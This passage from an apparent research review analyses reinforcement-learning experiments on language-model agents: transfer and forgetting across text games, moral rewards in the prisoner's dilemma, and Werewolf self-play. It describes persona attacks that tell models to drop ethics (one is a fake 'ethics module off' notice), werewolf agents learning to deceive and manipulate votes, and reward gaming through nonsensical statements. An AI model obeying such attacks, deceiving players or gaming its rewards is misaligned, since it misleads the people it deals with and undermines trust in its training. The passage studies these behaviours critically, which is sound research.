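| ALFWorld | 34.3 | 29.6 | 36.1 | 92.0 | 72.9 |
| BabyAI | 10.3 | 29.4 | 39.3 | 28.1 | 88.8 |

On average, training raised the score by 41 points in the training environment and by 3.4 points elsewhere. BabyAI accounted for more than 60% of the improvement elsewhere, and every agent trained in another environment improved on it. The average gain in the other four environments was only 1.7 points.

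The clearest success is the agent trained in SearchQA, whose WebShop score rose from 28.6 to 47.1. In an example from Xi and colleagues, the untrained model searched the shop for the customer's whole request and got many irrelevant products, while the trained agent searched for the key details and found the right item. Searching selectively looks like a disposition in the strict sense, since the agent learned it from answering questions and then used it while shopping. But the same training lowered the ALFWorld score from 26.6 to 16.8. Xi and colleagues find that transfer to ALFWorld is hard, partly because it returns "Nothing happens" for every invalid command, which doesn't show the agent what to correct.

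The worst case is the larger model trained on BabyAI, whose WebShop score fell from 28.6 to 10.3. BabyAI lists the available commands at every step, and Xi and colleagues think the model came to depend on this list. However, the three-billion-parameter model trained with the same list, and its WebShop score rose from 15.3 to 28.4. In ALFWorld, by contrast, BabyAI training lowered the smaller model's score from 13.2 to 4.5 and left the larger model's almost unchanged. Dependence on the list therefore can't be the whole explanation. Averaging over eight attempts makes each score more precise, but it doesn't measure how much the scores would vary if the researchers repeated the training, so a single surprising score deserves little trust.

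Agents also made different kinds of mistakes outside their training environment. Xi and colleagues had GPT-5-mini sort the failed attempts into eight categories. In WebShop, forgetting or contradicting earlier steps accounted for 4.3% of errors by agents trained there and 21.9% of errors by agents trained elsewhere. Overconfidence, in which an agent settles on an answer without checking it, made up more than 10% of errors in every setting.

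### Which training environments do the least harm

Transfer depends heavily on the training environment. In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) looked for properties of an environment that predict how well an agent trained there performs elsewhere. They trained Llama-3.1-8B with GRPO in one of four environments (WebShop, Sokoban, ALFWorld or ScienceWorld) and tested it in the others, with three runs per combination.

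The original model almost never succeeded in WebShop or ScienceWorld, so Liu and colleagues could not have detected a decline there. They therefore prepared two starting models. One received 20 steps of reinforcement learning in WebShop, which raised its success rate there to 34%. The other received supervised training on expert demonstrations from ScienceWorld and on recordings of a model's own play in ALFWorld and WebShop. This kind of supervised training before reinforcement learning is often called mid-training.

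The next table shows results for the mid-trained model. The last column gives the average change in success rate, in percentage points, across the three environments where the model didn't train.

| Training environment | Characters per description | Average episode length | Gain in that environment | Average change elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceWorld | 2,851 | 43.5 steps | +20.2 | −2.2 |
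| Sokoban | 3,114 | 44.0 steps | +35.7 | −3.7 |
| WebShop | 3,063 | 33.9 steps | +28.7 | −4.7 |
| ALFWorld | 1,572 | 42.0 steps | +60.6 | −6.7 |

All 12 results outside the training environment were worse than before training. Liu and colleagues conclude that agents lose less performance when the training environment has more information to process and requires more complex planning. How realistic the training environment was didn't seem to matter. In ScienceWorld, a simulated laboratory, the agent trained on the abstract box-pushing puzzle Sokoban scored 13%, compared with 10% for the agent trained on ALFWorld's household tasks.

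Four environments are too few to establish such a pattern, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. Their measure of planning also combines solution length with failure rate, because they count every failed episode as 50 steps. An agent that solves a puzzle in eight steps 14% of the time, and fails otherwise, averages about 44 steps. The environment would appear to require long plans even though its solutions are short.

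Another explanation is that agents lose more elsewhere when they learn more in training, since the ALFWorld agent had both the largest gain and the largest loss. To check this, Liu and colleagues trained the Sokoban agent for twice as long, until its gain reached 68 points. It still scored higher in WebShop than the ALFWorld agent (36.9% compared with 30.5%), which suggests that the size of the gain doesn't determine the loss by itself. But the extra learning did lower its ScienceWorld score, which fell to 9.7%, about the same as the ALFWorld agent's 10.0%.

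Liu and colleagues then tested one of the two properties directly by adding irrelevant text, such as a remark that the wall is blue, to the descriptions in about half of the training episodes. The tasks and rewards stayed the same. If richer descriptions protect an agent's other abilities, the added text should reduce the loss of those abilities.

| Trained in | Tested in | First model: usual text | First model: added text | Mid-trained: usual text | Mid-trained: added text |
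|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | WebShop | 15.2% | 23.8% | 30.5% | 30.3% |
| ALFWorld | Sokoban | 14.0% | 11.2% | 9.8% | 11.0% |
| ALFWorld | ScienceWorld | – | – | 10.0% | 12.5% |
| WebShop | ALFWorld | 10.8% | 17.8% | 17.0% | 25.8% |
| WebShop | Sokoban | 12.8% | 11.0% | 9.0% | 11.8% |
| WebShop | ScienceWorld | – | – | 13.8% | 15.5% |
| Sokoban | ALFWorld | 20.5% | 21.2% | 20.0% | 20.8% |
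| Sokoban | WebShop | 15.0% | 24.8% | 34.0% | 37.0% |
| Sokoban | ScienceWorld | – | – | 13.0% | 13.0% |

The added text raised the success rate in 11 of 15 comparisons and lowered it in three, with an average gain of 2.8 points. It hardly affected performance in the training environments. This is better evidence than the correlation, because Liu and colleagues changed the descriptions without changing the game. But irrelevant text differs from a rich environment. It may have helped by giving the agents practice at ignoring distractions, whereas the long descriptions in Sokoban give the positions of walls and boxes, which the agent needs.

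One addition Liu and colleagues suggest for ALFWorld is a monitor showing a random page from WebShop. An agent trained with such pages has already read text from WebShop, which is supposed to be new to it, so a later gain there would be harder to interpret. Liu and colleagues didn't manipulate planning complexity, because that would change the tasks themselves.

### Mid-training and written reasoning

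Comparing the two starting models suggests that mid-training protects the abilities it covers but leaves others vulnerable to decline. The table shows how success rates changed after reinforcement learning in a different environment.

| Trained in | Tested in | Covered by mid-training | First model | Mid-trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | WebShop | Yes | 34.4% to 15.0% | 38.3% to 34.0% |
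| Sokoban | ALFWorld | Yes | 25.8% to 20.5% | 21.9% to 20.0% |
| WebShop | ALFWorld | Yes | 25.8% to 10.8% | 21.9% to 17.0% |
| WebShop | Sokoban | No | 12.5% to 12.8% | 14.1% to 9.0% |
| ALFWorld | Sokoban | No | 12.5% to 14.0% | 14.1% to 9.8% |

The recordings from ALFWorld and WebShop included failed attempts, so the model didn't need expert demonstrations from these environments to retain more of its ability in them. The evidence of harm to other abilities is weaker because it all comes from Sokoban, where both models started with low scores.

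When Liu and colleagues repeated the training without written reasoning, the agents did worse outside their training environment in 13 of 17 comparisons. The mid-trained agent that learned ALFWorld without reasoning succeeded in 1% of WebShop episodes, compared with 30.5% for the agent that reasoned. Reasoning mattered less in the training environment, and the first model succeeded more often in ALFWorld without it (77% compared with 73%).

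Leaving out reasoning can help an agent in the game where it trains but hurt it much more elsewhere. This complicates Zhang and Zhang's finding that GRPO agents often learn ALFWorld and WebShop better without reasoning. Liu and colleagues suggest that reasoning keeps the agent from relying on shallow patterns that work in only one game.

However, the agents that trained without reasoning also had to play without it in the tests. Reasoning can help even an untrained model, so some of the gap might have existed before training. Testing the starting models without reasoning would give the missing baseline. If the mid-trained model also scored about 1% in WebShop that way, training in ALFWorld couldn't have caused the collapse.

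### Forgetting an earlier environment

An agent may also lose behaviour it has already learned from reward. Xi and colleagues measured this by training the seven-billion-parameter model in one environment until it stopped improving, then in a second, for all 20 ordered pairs of environments. Each row below tracks the agent's score in the first environment.

| Learned first | Score before second training | After WebShop | After SearchQA | After TextCraft | After ALFWorld | After BabyAI |
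|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 86.5 | – | 85.1 | 86.3 | 86.0 | 86.4 |
| SearchQA | 46.1 | 46.2 | – | 46.2 | 42.9 | 45.4 |
| TextCraft | 80.9 | 77.0 | 71.6 | – | 76.5 | 74.9 |
| ALFWorld | 92.0 | 87.8 | 90.6 | 91.2 | – | 85.6 |
| BabyAI | 88.8 | 90.7 | 89.4 | 88.6 | 89.3 | – |

The average loss was 2 points. The largest, about 9 points, was in TextCraft after training in SearchQA. Xi and colleagues see this as a sign that reinforcement learning preserves earlier abilities. They didn't train a comparable series of agents by behavioural cloning, so their experiment can't show that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than other methods.

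They also write that training in one environment first helps in the second, where agents match or exceed the scores of agents trained only there. Their final figures mostly don't support this. The agent trained in two environments did better in only five of the 20 pairs and scored 2.3 points lower on average. An agent that learned ALFWorld first reached only 75.6 in BabyAI, compared with 88.8 for an agent trained only in BabyAI. Earlier training may still have helped agents learn faster, but it didn't usually raise their final scores.

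Scores in the three environments where an agent had never trained were much less stable. The second round of training changed them by −23 to +23 points, with an average change close to zero. For example, the ALFWorld agent's BabyAI score fell from 72.9 to 49.7 after further training in WebShop, well below the untrained model's 67.0. Its ALFWorld score fell by only about 4 points. Further training could erase abilities that had merely carried over, while leaving those the agent had practised for reward mostly intact.

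The order of training also affected these abilities. An agent trained in BabyAI and then SearchQA scored 40.6 in TextCraft, while one trained in the opposite order scored 25.0. Xi and colleagues suggest that BabyAI's detailed feedback makes it a good first step before the stricter SearchQA.

Agents trained in all five environments one after another performed about as well overall as an agent trained on a random mixture of all the tasks, although long sequences caused more noticeable forgetting in ALFWorld and SearchQA. Someone who has all the environments from the start could therefore mix them, and training in sequence also works reasonably well when new ones are added later.

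Liu and colleagues found much more forgetting in one case. Their first model learned WebShop in 20 steps of reinforcement learning, and 150 more steps in ALFWorld or Sokoban cut its WebShop success rate from 34% to 15%. Xi and colleagues' agents lost less than 2 points in WebShop after training in a second environment. One possible reason is that Xi's agents had practised until they stopped improving, so the skill was more firmly established. The teams also used different models, which could matter as much.

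Differences in earlier training may explain part of the disagreement about transfer. Training in ALFWorld raised the WebShop scores of both Qwen2.5 models by about 6 points but lowered those of both Llama models. The Llama models had already been trained for WebShop, so they had WebShop skills to lose, while the researchers had given the Qwen2.5 models no such training. Researchers could test this explanation by training Qwen2.5 in WebShop until it scores about 35, then continuing its training in ALFWorld.

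### The effect on general language ability

Training on game reward might also damage abilities unrelated to games. Tan and colleagues tested LLaMA-7B on four multiple-choice benchmarks before and after training it in VirtualHome. The benchmarks were ARC-C (school science), HellaSwag (choosing the most plausible continuation of a text), PIQA (everyday physical knowledge), and MMLU (dozens of academic and professional subjects).

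| Model | ARC-C | HellaSwag | PIQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.42 | 0.57 | 0.79 | 0.33 |
| After the pancake task | 0.43 | 0.58 | 0.79 | 0.32 |
| After the television task | 0.43 | 0.58 | 0.79 | 0.30 |

Tan and colleagues conclude that training caused no significant loss. The first three benchmarks support this, because LLaMA-7B started well above chance on each and a serious decline would have been visible. MMLU is a poor test for this model because its untrained score was only 0.08 above the 0.25 expected from guessing among four answers. Even if training had erased everything the model knew about the subjects tested, its score would have dropped by only 0.08.

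The television agent's fall from 0.33 to 0.30 is more than a third of that small margin. The fall is probably not just noise, because the uncertainty in single-subject scores, about 0.03 to 0.05, mostly averages out over dozens of subjects. The agent's score fell from 0.37 to 0.27 in philosophy but rose from 0.27 to 0.33 in machine learning. It trained for 200,000 steps, four times as many as the pancake agent, which lost only 0.01. Two agents are too few to tell whether the longer training or the different task caused the larger loss.

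All four benchmarks require the model to choose among given answers, which resembles choosing from a list of commands, so they might not detect a decline in the model's ability to write its own text. Removing TWOSOME's LoRA matrices would undo any such decline. GLAM changed all of Flan-T5's weights, and Carta and colleagues left the effect on the model's other abilities to future work.

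## How rewards for cooperative or moral conduct change a model's choices

Walking to a green ball or heating a pancake affects nobody else, so an agent's success at these tasks is little evidence of how it would treat another player. Researchers study that with games in which one player's choice helps or harms another. Language models don't reliably act morally in such games without further training. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) tested leading models of the time in repeated games where acting morally lowered a player's payoff. The models often failed to act morally, even when the prompt made the moral context explicit.

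Jiminy Cricket (2021) and MACHIAVELLI (2023) are collections of text games with moral labels on the player's actions. MACHIAVELLI has 134 games, with labels for conduct such as deception, stealing and killing. In *Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (2025), Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues trained DRRN agents to earn points in ten of these games. The agents scored 29.7 points on average, compared with 12.0 for random play, and committed 62% more ethical violations. A reward for points can therefore favour harmful conduct. But the reward-trained players in both collections weren't language models fine-tuned as policies, so these results can't show how reward changes a pretrained tendency to cooperate or deceive. Mujtaba and colleagues also had LLaMA 2 7B play, but they only prompted it.

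### The prisoner's dilemma

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing what the other will do. *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents* (Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) used the payoffs below, with the agent's points listed first and the opponent's second.

| | Opponent cooperates | Opponent defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Agent defects | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

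Whatever the opponent does, defecting gives the agent 1 more point in that round and gives the opponent 3 fewer. But each player gets only 1 point if both defect, compared with 3 if both cooperate.

In the iterated version, the two play repeatedly and can respond to earlier moves. One well-known strategy is tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move. If tit-for-tat begins by cooperating, an agent that always cooperates earns 3 points in every round, while one that always defects earns 4 once and 1 from then on. With a discount factor of $\gamma$, constant cooperation is worth more if

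$$\frac{3}{1-\gamma} > 4 + \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma},$$

which is true whenever $\gamma$ is above one third. Even a selfish agent should therefore cooperate with tit-for-tat if it gives enough weight to later rounds.

Tennant and colleagues trained Gemma2-2b-it, a model with two billion parameters, using PPO, LoRA and a KL penalty. The prompt shows the payoff table and both players' previous moves, but never mentions cooperation or the prisoner's dilemma. The moves have the neutral labels "action1" (cooperate) and "action2" (defect). The model has to state which action would achieve the highest score by replying with only one of the labels, and any other reply earns −6. They did five runs per reward, each with 1,000 episodes of five rounds against tit-for-tat.

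The researchers compared four rewards. One comes from deontological ethics, which judges actions by rules, and another from utilitarianism, which judges them by everyone's welfare. The last two columns of the table show which move earns more reward in the current round, and by how much.

| Reward | Definition | If the opponent last cooperated | If the opponent last defected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game | The agent's own points | Defect, by 1 | Defect, by 1 |
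| Deontological | −3 for defecting against an opponent who last cooperated, otherwise 0 | Cooperate, by 3 | No difference |
| Utilitarian | Both players' points added together | Cooperate, by 2 | Cooperate, by 2 |
| Game and deontological | The agent's own points, with the same penalty of 3 | Cooperate, by 2 | Defect, by 1 |

The agents' behaviour matched the predictions in these columns almost exactly. With the game reward, the agent learned to defect nearly 100% of the time. Defecting is the best choice in a single round but does poorly against tit-for-tat over many rounds, so training apparently credited each move only with the points from its own round.

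With the deontological reward, the agent avoided defecting against a cooperator nearly 100% of the time. The utilitarian agent learned mutual cooperation. With the combined reward, the agent avoided the penalized move but cooperated in only about half of the rounds. An agent that had learned the best policy in the table would do the same, because it would copy its opponent's last move while tit-for-tat copied the agent's, and the random moves at the start of each episode would keep repeating.

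The moral rewards also outweighed the prompt's instruction to get the highest score. When Tennant and colleagues trained two copies of the model against each other, the results were similar, though the utilitarian and combined agents defected slightly more.

The deontological agent also tended to cooperate after an opponent's defection, where its reward was the same for either move. Training that raised the probability of "action1" after cooperation may have also raised it after defection, because the two prompts are very similar. The agent rarely saw the defection prompt, since tit-for-tat stops defecting once the agent cooperates. In later tests against a random opponent, the agent mostly defected after a defection, so the extra cooperation wasn't a stable tendency.

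These experiments can't measure how far the agents moved from their pretrained preferences, because the untrained Gemma rarely gave a valid answer, even when asked to care about a moral value. The comparison between rewards is stronger evidence, since the same model, prompt and algorithm led to opposite conduct under different rewards. Tennant and colleagues left out about one in six early runs, which never produced a valid label.

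### Replacing a selfish policy

Tennant and colleagues also trained agents on the game reward for 500 episodes and then on a moral reward for another 500. They call this "unlearning", by which they mean changing the agent's priorities, not removing knowledge.

Retraining an agent that has learned to defect should be harder than training a cooperative agent from the start. If the agent always defects, a tit-for-tat opponent soon defects too, and the deontological penalty then stops applying. With random moves at the start of each five-round episode, the penalty would apply in only about one round in five. The utilitarian reward favours cooperation in every round, but an agent that has nearly stopped cooperating rarely discovers this.

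Both moral rewards made the agents more cooperative, but less so than agents trained on a moral reward for all 1,000 episodes. The shorter moral training could explain the gap. A fairer comparison would be with the agents trained only on a moral reward, after their first 500 episodes.

Tennant and colleagues write that the retrained agents played much like the purely moral ones in later tests. They also report that agents trained on anything other than a purely moral reward had higher moral regret, the difference between the highest moral reward available and the one they received. Reward could therefore largely reverse the selfish policy, though perhaps not completely.

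### Other games with the same format

Tennant and colleagues tested whether the agents had learned something more general by giving them four other games with two moves each. The prompts had the same format but used the new labels "action3" and "action4". The opponent moved at random. The next table shows the two players' average combined points per round for each of the agent's moves, calculated from the published payoffs.

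| Game | Agent cooperates | Agent defects |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 5 | 3 |
| Stag Hunt | 5.5 | 2.5 |
| Chicken | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| Bach or Stravinsky | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Defective Coordination | 1 | 4 |

An agent maximising the players' combined points should cooperate in the first three games and defect in Defective Coordination. The trained utilitarian agent almost always cooperated in all five. It therefore did badly in Defective Coordination, where mutual defection gives each player 4 points and mutual cooperation only 1, and where a selfish player would also defect. Tennant and colleagues suggest that training in the prisoner's dilemma biased the agent towards cooperation whatever its moral goal, or that it couldn't take the opponent's previous move into account.

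The deontological agent almost never broke its rule in any of the games, but the rule is easy to follow because it doesn't depend on the payoffs. An agent can follow it by always cooperating, or by copying the opponent's last move, without reading the payoff table.

*MoralReason* (2025) objects that the training and test games are too similar to demonstrate generalization. The published example prompts support this objection, since they differ only in the payoff table. They also all give the previous round's score as 4 points to 0, and that score contradicts the payoff tables of the four new games. If the actual test prompts did this too, the agents received inconsistent information.

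### A value, a label or a response to the prompt

The utilitarian agent's mistake resembles goal misgeneralization, in which an agent remains competent in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal. In one example from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco et al., 2022), an agent was trained to reach a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a video-game level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent still avoided obstacles skilfully but often ran past the coin to the end of the level. Reaching the coin and reaching the end had coincided in training, so the reward couldn't favour one goal over the other.

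In the prisoner's dilemma, too, cooperating raises the combined score. The agent cooperated in Defective Coordination, where doing so doesn't raise that score. But choosing between two labels takes so little skill that we can't easily tell whether the agent was competently pursuing the wrong goal or failing to use the payoff table.

There are at least three possible interpretations of what the agents learned: a value, such as concern for both players' points; a preference for a particular action label; or a response to other features of the training prompt, such as an action's place in the table. Researchers can tell these apart by changing one thing at a time, and Tennant and colleagues ran such tests in their appendix.

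| Readings to separate | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Value or label | Keep the payoffs and swap the meanings of "action1" and "action2" | The agents kept their old labels, so the selfish agent appeared moral and the moral agents appeared worse |
| Value or response to the prompt | Keep the payoffs and the meanings of the labels, but reverse the rows and columns of the table | The selfish agent now chose to cooperate as often as it used to defect |
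| Label or response to the prompt | Keep the layout and use new labels | The agents behaved much as before |

No single explanation fits all three results. When the old labels were present, the agents followed them even though the cooperative action was still first in the table. With new labels, they relied at least partly on the table's layout. Reversing only the rows or only the columns made little difference, so they weren't simply choosing the top or bottom row. A learned value should have persisted through all of these changes, since the payoffs stayed the same.

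The payoffs determined what the agents first learned. When Tennant and colleagues reversed the labels from the start of training, agents trained on the game reward still defected nearly 100% of the time. The model learned from its payoffs which answer to give, then apparently linked that answer to the labels and layout it had seen.

One of the prompts without a payoff table told the model only that it was playing a game with another agent and had to choose "action3" or "action4". Most of the trained models answered with one of these labels more than 80% of the time, and the deontological model strongly favoured the one that had meant cooperation in the other tests. Nothing in this prompt makes either action kinder, and Tennant and colleagues acknowledge that the model may simply have learned to choose the lower number.

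The best evidence for a broader moral tendency comes from a story about two flatmates, in which "action3" means cleaning the flat and "action4" means waiting for the other person to do it. The agents chose more randomly than in the original game, but the moral ones still leaned towards cleaning and the selfish one towards waiting. The cooperative action again had the lower number, so giving cleaning the higher number would show whether the agents were responding to the story or the label.

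This dependence on the prompt resembles the prompt overfitting in household and grid games, where an agent that fails to understand a renamed command wanders around a room. But in the test with swapped labels, the morally trained agents followed the instructions correctly and still treated their opponents worse.

### Rewards for moral reasoning

If a model replies only with a label, its answers can't show why it cooperated. Supervised fine-tuning has the same limitation if it trains the model only on final choices. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025), for example, trained GPT-4o on the moves that would be best for a selfish or a morally motivated player in a turn-based prisoner's dilemma. *MoralReason* argues that training should also cover the reasoning behind the choice.

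*Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?* (Singh, 2026) compared rewards for actions with rewards for reasoning. Gemma-2-27B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B played the prisoner's dilemma against tit-for-tat and were trained with PPO and LoRA for at most 200 episodes. One version of each model received only the game's points. Another also received a moral reward for its actions, based on Tennant and colleagues' method. For a third, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the model's moral reasoning from 0 to 4, based on whether it was consistent with deontological ethics, whether it was sound, whether it supported the chosen action, and whether the model was trying to game the score.

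Singh then tested the models on 30 short stories outside the game. In one, a poor family can't pay for a sick child's medicine while a wealthy customer waits impatiently. Each story has four options, each scored from 0 to 1 for harm, deception, manipulation, selfishness and unfairness. The ethical score is the average of these five scores, and lower is better.

The models also faced five persona attacks, which are instructions to play a role that rejects morality. Singh placed them in the system message, the part of the prompt that sets the model's general behaviour. The five were a self-declared pragmatist, an invented economist who calls morality a bias, the scheming Lord Varys from *Game of Thrones*, a false notice that the model's ethics module is switched off, and a persona who insists that the apparently immoral choice is the ethical one. The table gives the average rise in the ethical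 score under attack, so a smaller rise means more resistance.

| Model | Untrained | Game points only | Moral reward for actions | Moral reward for reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, 27 billion | 0.162 ± 0.065 | 0.153 ± 0.066 | 0.032 ± 0.040 | 0.031 ± 0.037 |
| Gemma, 9 billion | 0.180 ± 0.066 | 0.134 ± 0.072 | 0.046 ± 0.056 | 0.061 ± 0.053 |
| Llama, 8 billion | 0.046 ± 0.077 | 0.071 ± 0.065 | 0.043 ± 0.057 | 0.027 ± 0.054 |

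For the largest model, rewarding moral reasoning reduced the damage from attacks by a factor of 5.2, and rewarding moral actions worked about as well. The results for Llama are too uncertain to show an effect. Lord Varys was the most effective attack on the morally trained Gemma models. Under this attack, the larger Gemma's ethical score fell from 0.265 before training to about 0.13 after either kind of moral training. Training did not protect the smaller Gemma, whose score was 0.246 before and 0.264 to 0.288 after.

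These tests rule out a preference for "action1" as one of the simple explanations for Tennant and colleagues' results. The stories have their own options and no payoff table, so that preference can't explain better choices in them.

### Testing whether the moral content matters

In a second experiment with the largest model, Singh added personas to a quarter of the training episodes, used 205 stories and repeated the training with five random seeds. Two control groups received random rewards between 0 and 4, one with personas in training and one without.

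| Training | Average rise under attack | Ethical score as Varys | Ethical score as Cersei |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.175 | 0.280 | 0.322 |
| Random reward, with personas | 0.168 | 0.282 | 0.321 |
| Random reward, without personas | 0.177 | 0.285 | 0.320 |
| Moral reward for actions, with personas | 0.045 | 0.197 | 0.191 |
| Moral reward for reasoning, with personas | 0.030 | 0.167 | 0.151 |

The rise was 5.8 times smaller than in the untrained model with the reward for reasoning, and 3.9 times smaller with the reward for actions. Random rewards had no clear effect, so neither exposure to personas nor PPO updates alone made the model more resistant.

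Varys and Cersei, another *Game of Thrones* character, did not appear in training. Singh interprets the lower scores in the last two columns as generalization from the personas used in training. But in the first experiment, which trained without personas, the reward for reasoning had already lowered the score to 0.125 for Varys and 0.175 for Cersei. The two experiments used different stories, so the scores aren't directly comparable, but they give little reason to think that training with personas helped lower the scores for these characters.

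The success of the action reward is puzzling because the larger Gemma already cooperated in more than 95% of rounds before training, which left little conduct to correct. Singh counts only 10 positive action rewards in 3,040 training responses, and proposes that they nudged the model in a moral direction without visibly changing its behaviour in the game. But any sparse reward might have had the same effect. The random rewards don't test this because every response received one, and Singh acknowledges that the experiments lack a control with a sparse reward unrelated to morality.

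The evidence that moral content matters is better for the reasoning reward, because the random rewards had the same range and frequency. But random rewards, unlike a judge's scores, don't favour any consistent kind of answer, so a judge that scored clarity or politeness from 0 to 4 would be a better control. Singh also didn't check the judge's scores against human moral judgements, so the model may have learned Claude's preferences, or surface features such as naming ethical theories.

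The options in the final test already had fixed ethical scores, so the result doesn't depend on that judge, and a model couldn't improve it just by writing more impressive reasoning. But those scores came from a single research group, and Singh didn't measure how well the annotators agreed.

Training with either moral reward also lowered the larger Gemma's accuracy on 200 yes-or-no questions about common-sense morality and duties, from 78% to 66.5%. When the model trained on moral reasoning was given the persona who recommends immoral choices, its accuracy went back up to 75.5%, so it evidently hadn't lost all the knowledge behind its earlier answers. Training may have made it lean too far towards one answer, and the persona may have partly offset this. Choosing less harmful actions in stories didn't go together with better moral judgement.

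A model could resist these attacks without having a moral value. Every attack explicitly tells the model to ignore morality, so a model that paid less attention to the system message would seem more ethical. Training can't have eliminated role-play altogether, since Varys and Cersei still affected the model. Researchers could test how much of the resistance is specifically moral by giving the models harmless roles, such as a cautious accountant or a cheerful gardener, and measuring whether moral training made them worse at following these too.

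Singh also compared the model's internal representations before and after training, on a scale where 1 means identical structure. The average similarity was 0.82 after training with the moral reasoning reward and 0.98 after training with random rewards and personas, so the moral reward changed the representations much more. Singh then took the average difference between the trained and untrained models' representations of attacked prompts at one layer, scaled it up, and added it to the untrained model. This reduced the average rise under attack from 0.173 to 0.054, which is 83% of the reduction that training achieved.

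This method lowered Varys's score by 29%, about three quarters of the 40% reduction from training. It achieved about the same share of training's reduction for the other four attacks. Singh takes the 29% figure to mean that the method mostly fails against Varys, but the figures together suggest that one shared change explains much of the resistance to every attack, and that training did less against Varys.

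### Conduct that self-play didn't reward directly

Rewards can also encourage social behaviour that the researchers didn't specify. In *One Model, All Roles*, Jiang, Shi and colleagues (2026) had one model play every participant in a conversation and trained it with PPO on the outcome for each role. They first used SOTOPIA, a set of social situations where two people often have conflicting goals. In one, a seller wants $2.00 per pound for apples and the buyer wants to pay $1.50.

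The model was the seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. At the end of each conversation, GPT-5 scored both participants on seven criteria, including whether they achieved their goals, followed social rules and improved their relationship. The total was the reward. To evaluate the trained model, Jiang and colleagues had it talk to the untrained one in 100 conversations. They also measured five kinds of conduct that the reward did not score separately: seeking compromise, persuading, making promises about the future, expressing empathy and looking for mutual benefit. The trained model improved more on these than on the original criteria, especially in seeking compromise. For example, it offered a customer apples at $1.80 if they bought in bulk.

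The model received no separate reward for these skills, but they could still affect its reward. A compromise can help both participants partly achieve their goals, and empathy can improve the relationship score. GPT-5 judged the conversations in both training and evaluation, so the model may also have learned a style that GPT-5 scores highly. Human judges or an unrelated model could check this.

Jiang and colleagues also began with supervised fine-tuning, but they compared the final model with the original Qwen2.5, so the supervised stage could have produced some of the improvement. Testing the model after the supervised stage would separate that stage's effect from the effect of the reward.

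The second environment was Werewolf, a game in which a few players are secretly werewolves and the others try to identify them and vote them out. A four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model played all the roles. The winning side received a reward of 1 and the losing side 0, with a 25% reduction for players eliminated early. The reward included no term for honesty or cooperation. The table compares how often surviving and eliminated players showed certain behaviours.

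| Role and conduct | Survived | Eliminated |
|---|---|---|
| Werewolf hides its identity | 59% | 35% |
| Werewolf manipulates the vote | 43% | 26% |
| Werewolf helps its team | 41% | 32% |
| Villager protects players with special powers | 32% | 14% |
| Villager recognizes deception | 51% | 34% |

Jiang and colleagues describe these skills as emerging from training, but the table shows only that players with these skills tended to survive. It doesn't compare the model before and after training. The werewolves' win rate does support an effect of training, since it rose from about 55% to 72% when they used the trained model. But deception is part of a werewolf's role, and the model had already seen examples of it during supervised training on human experts' games. The reward probably strengthened deception that the model had learned from people.

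Rewarding only the winner also encouraged nonsense. One side always wins, even if everyone plays badly, so a player could repeat the game's instructions or mix several languages and still receive a reward. Jiang and colleagues had GPT-5 check whether each statement was natural, showed some reasoning and had the right format, and they gave statements that failed a turn-level reward of zero. Training easily broke down without these precautions, so the model's final conduct depended on these checks as well as on winning.

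The Werewolf results also don't show whether the model became more deceptive in general or only better at playing a werewolf. Researchers could test this by giving it a negotiation in which lying would help it but its role doesn't call for lying. They would need to compare its answers with those of the same model after supervised training but before reinforcement learning. If the final model lied more often, the reward for winning would have changed its conduct outside the game, rather than only teaching it to deceive when its role requires it.
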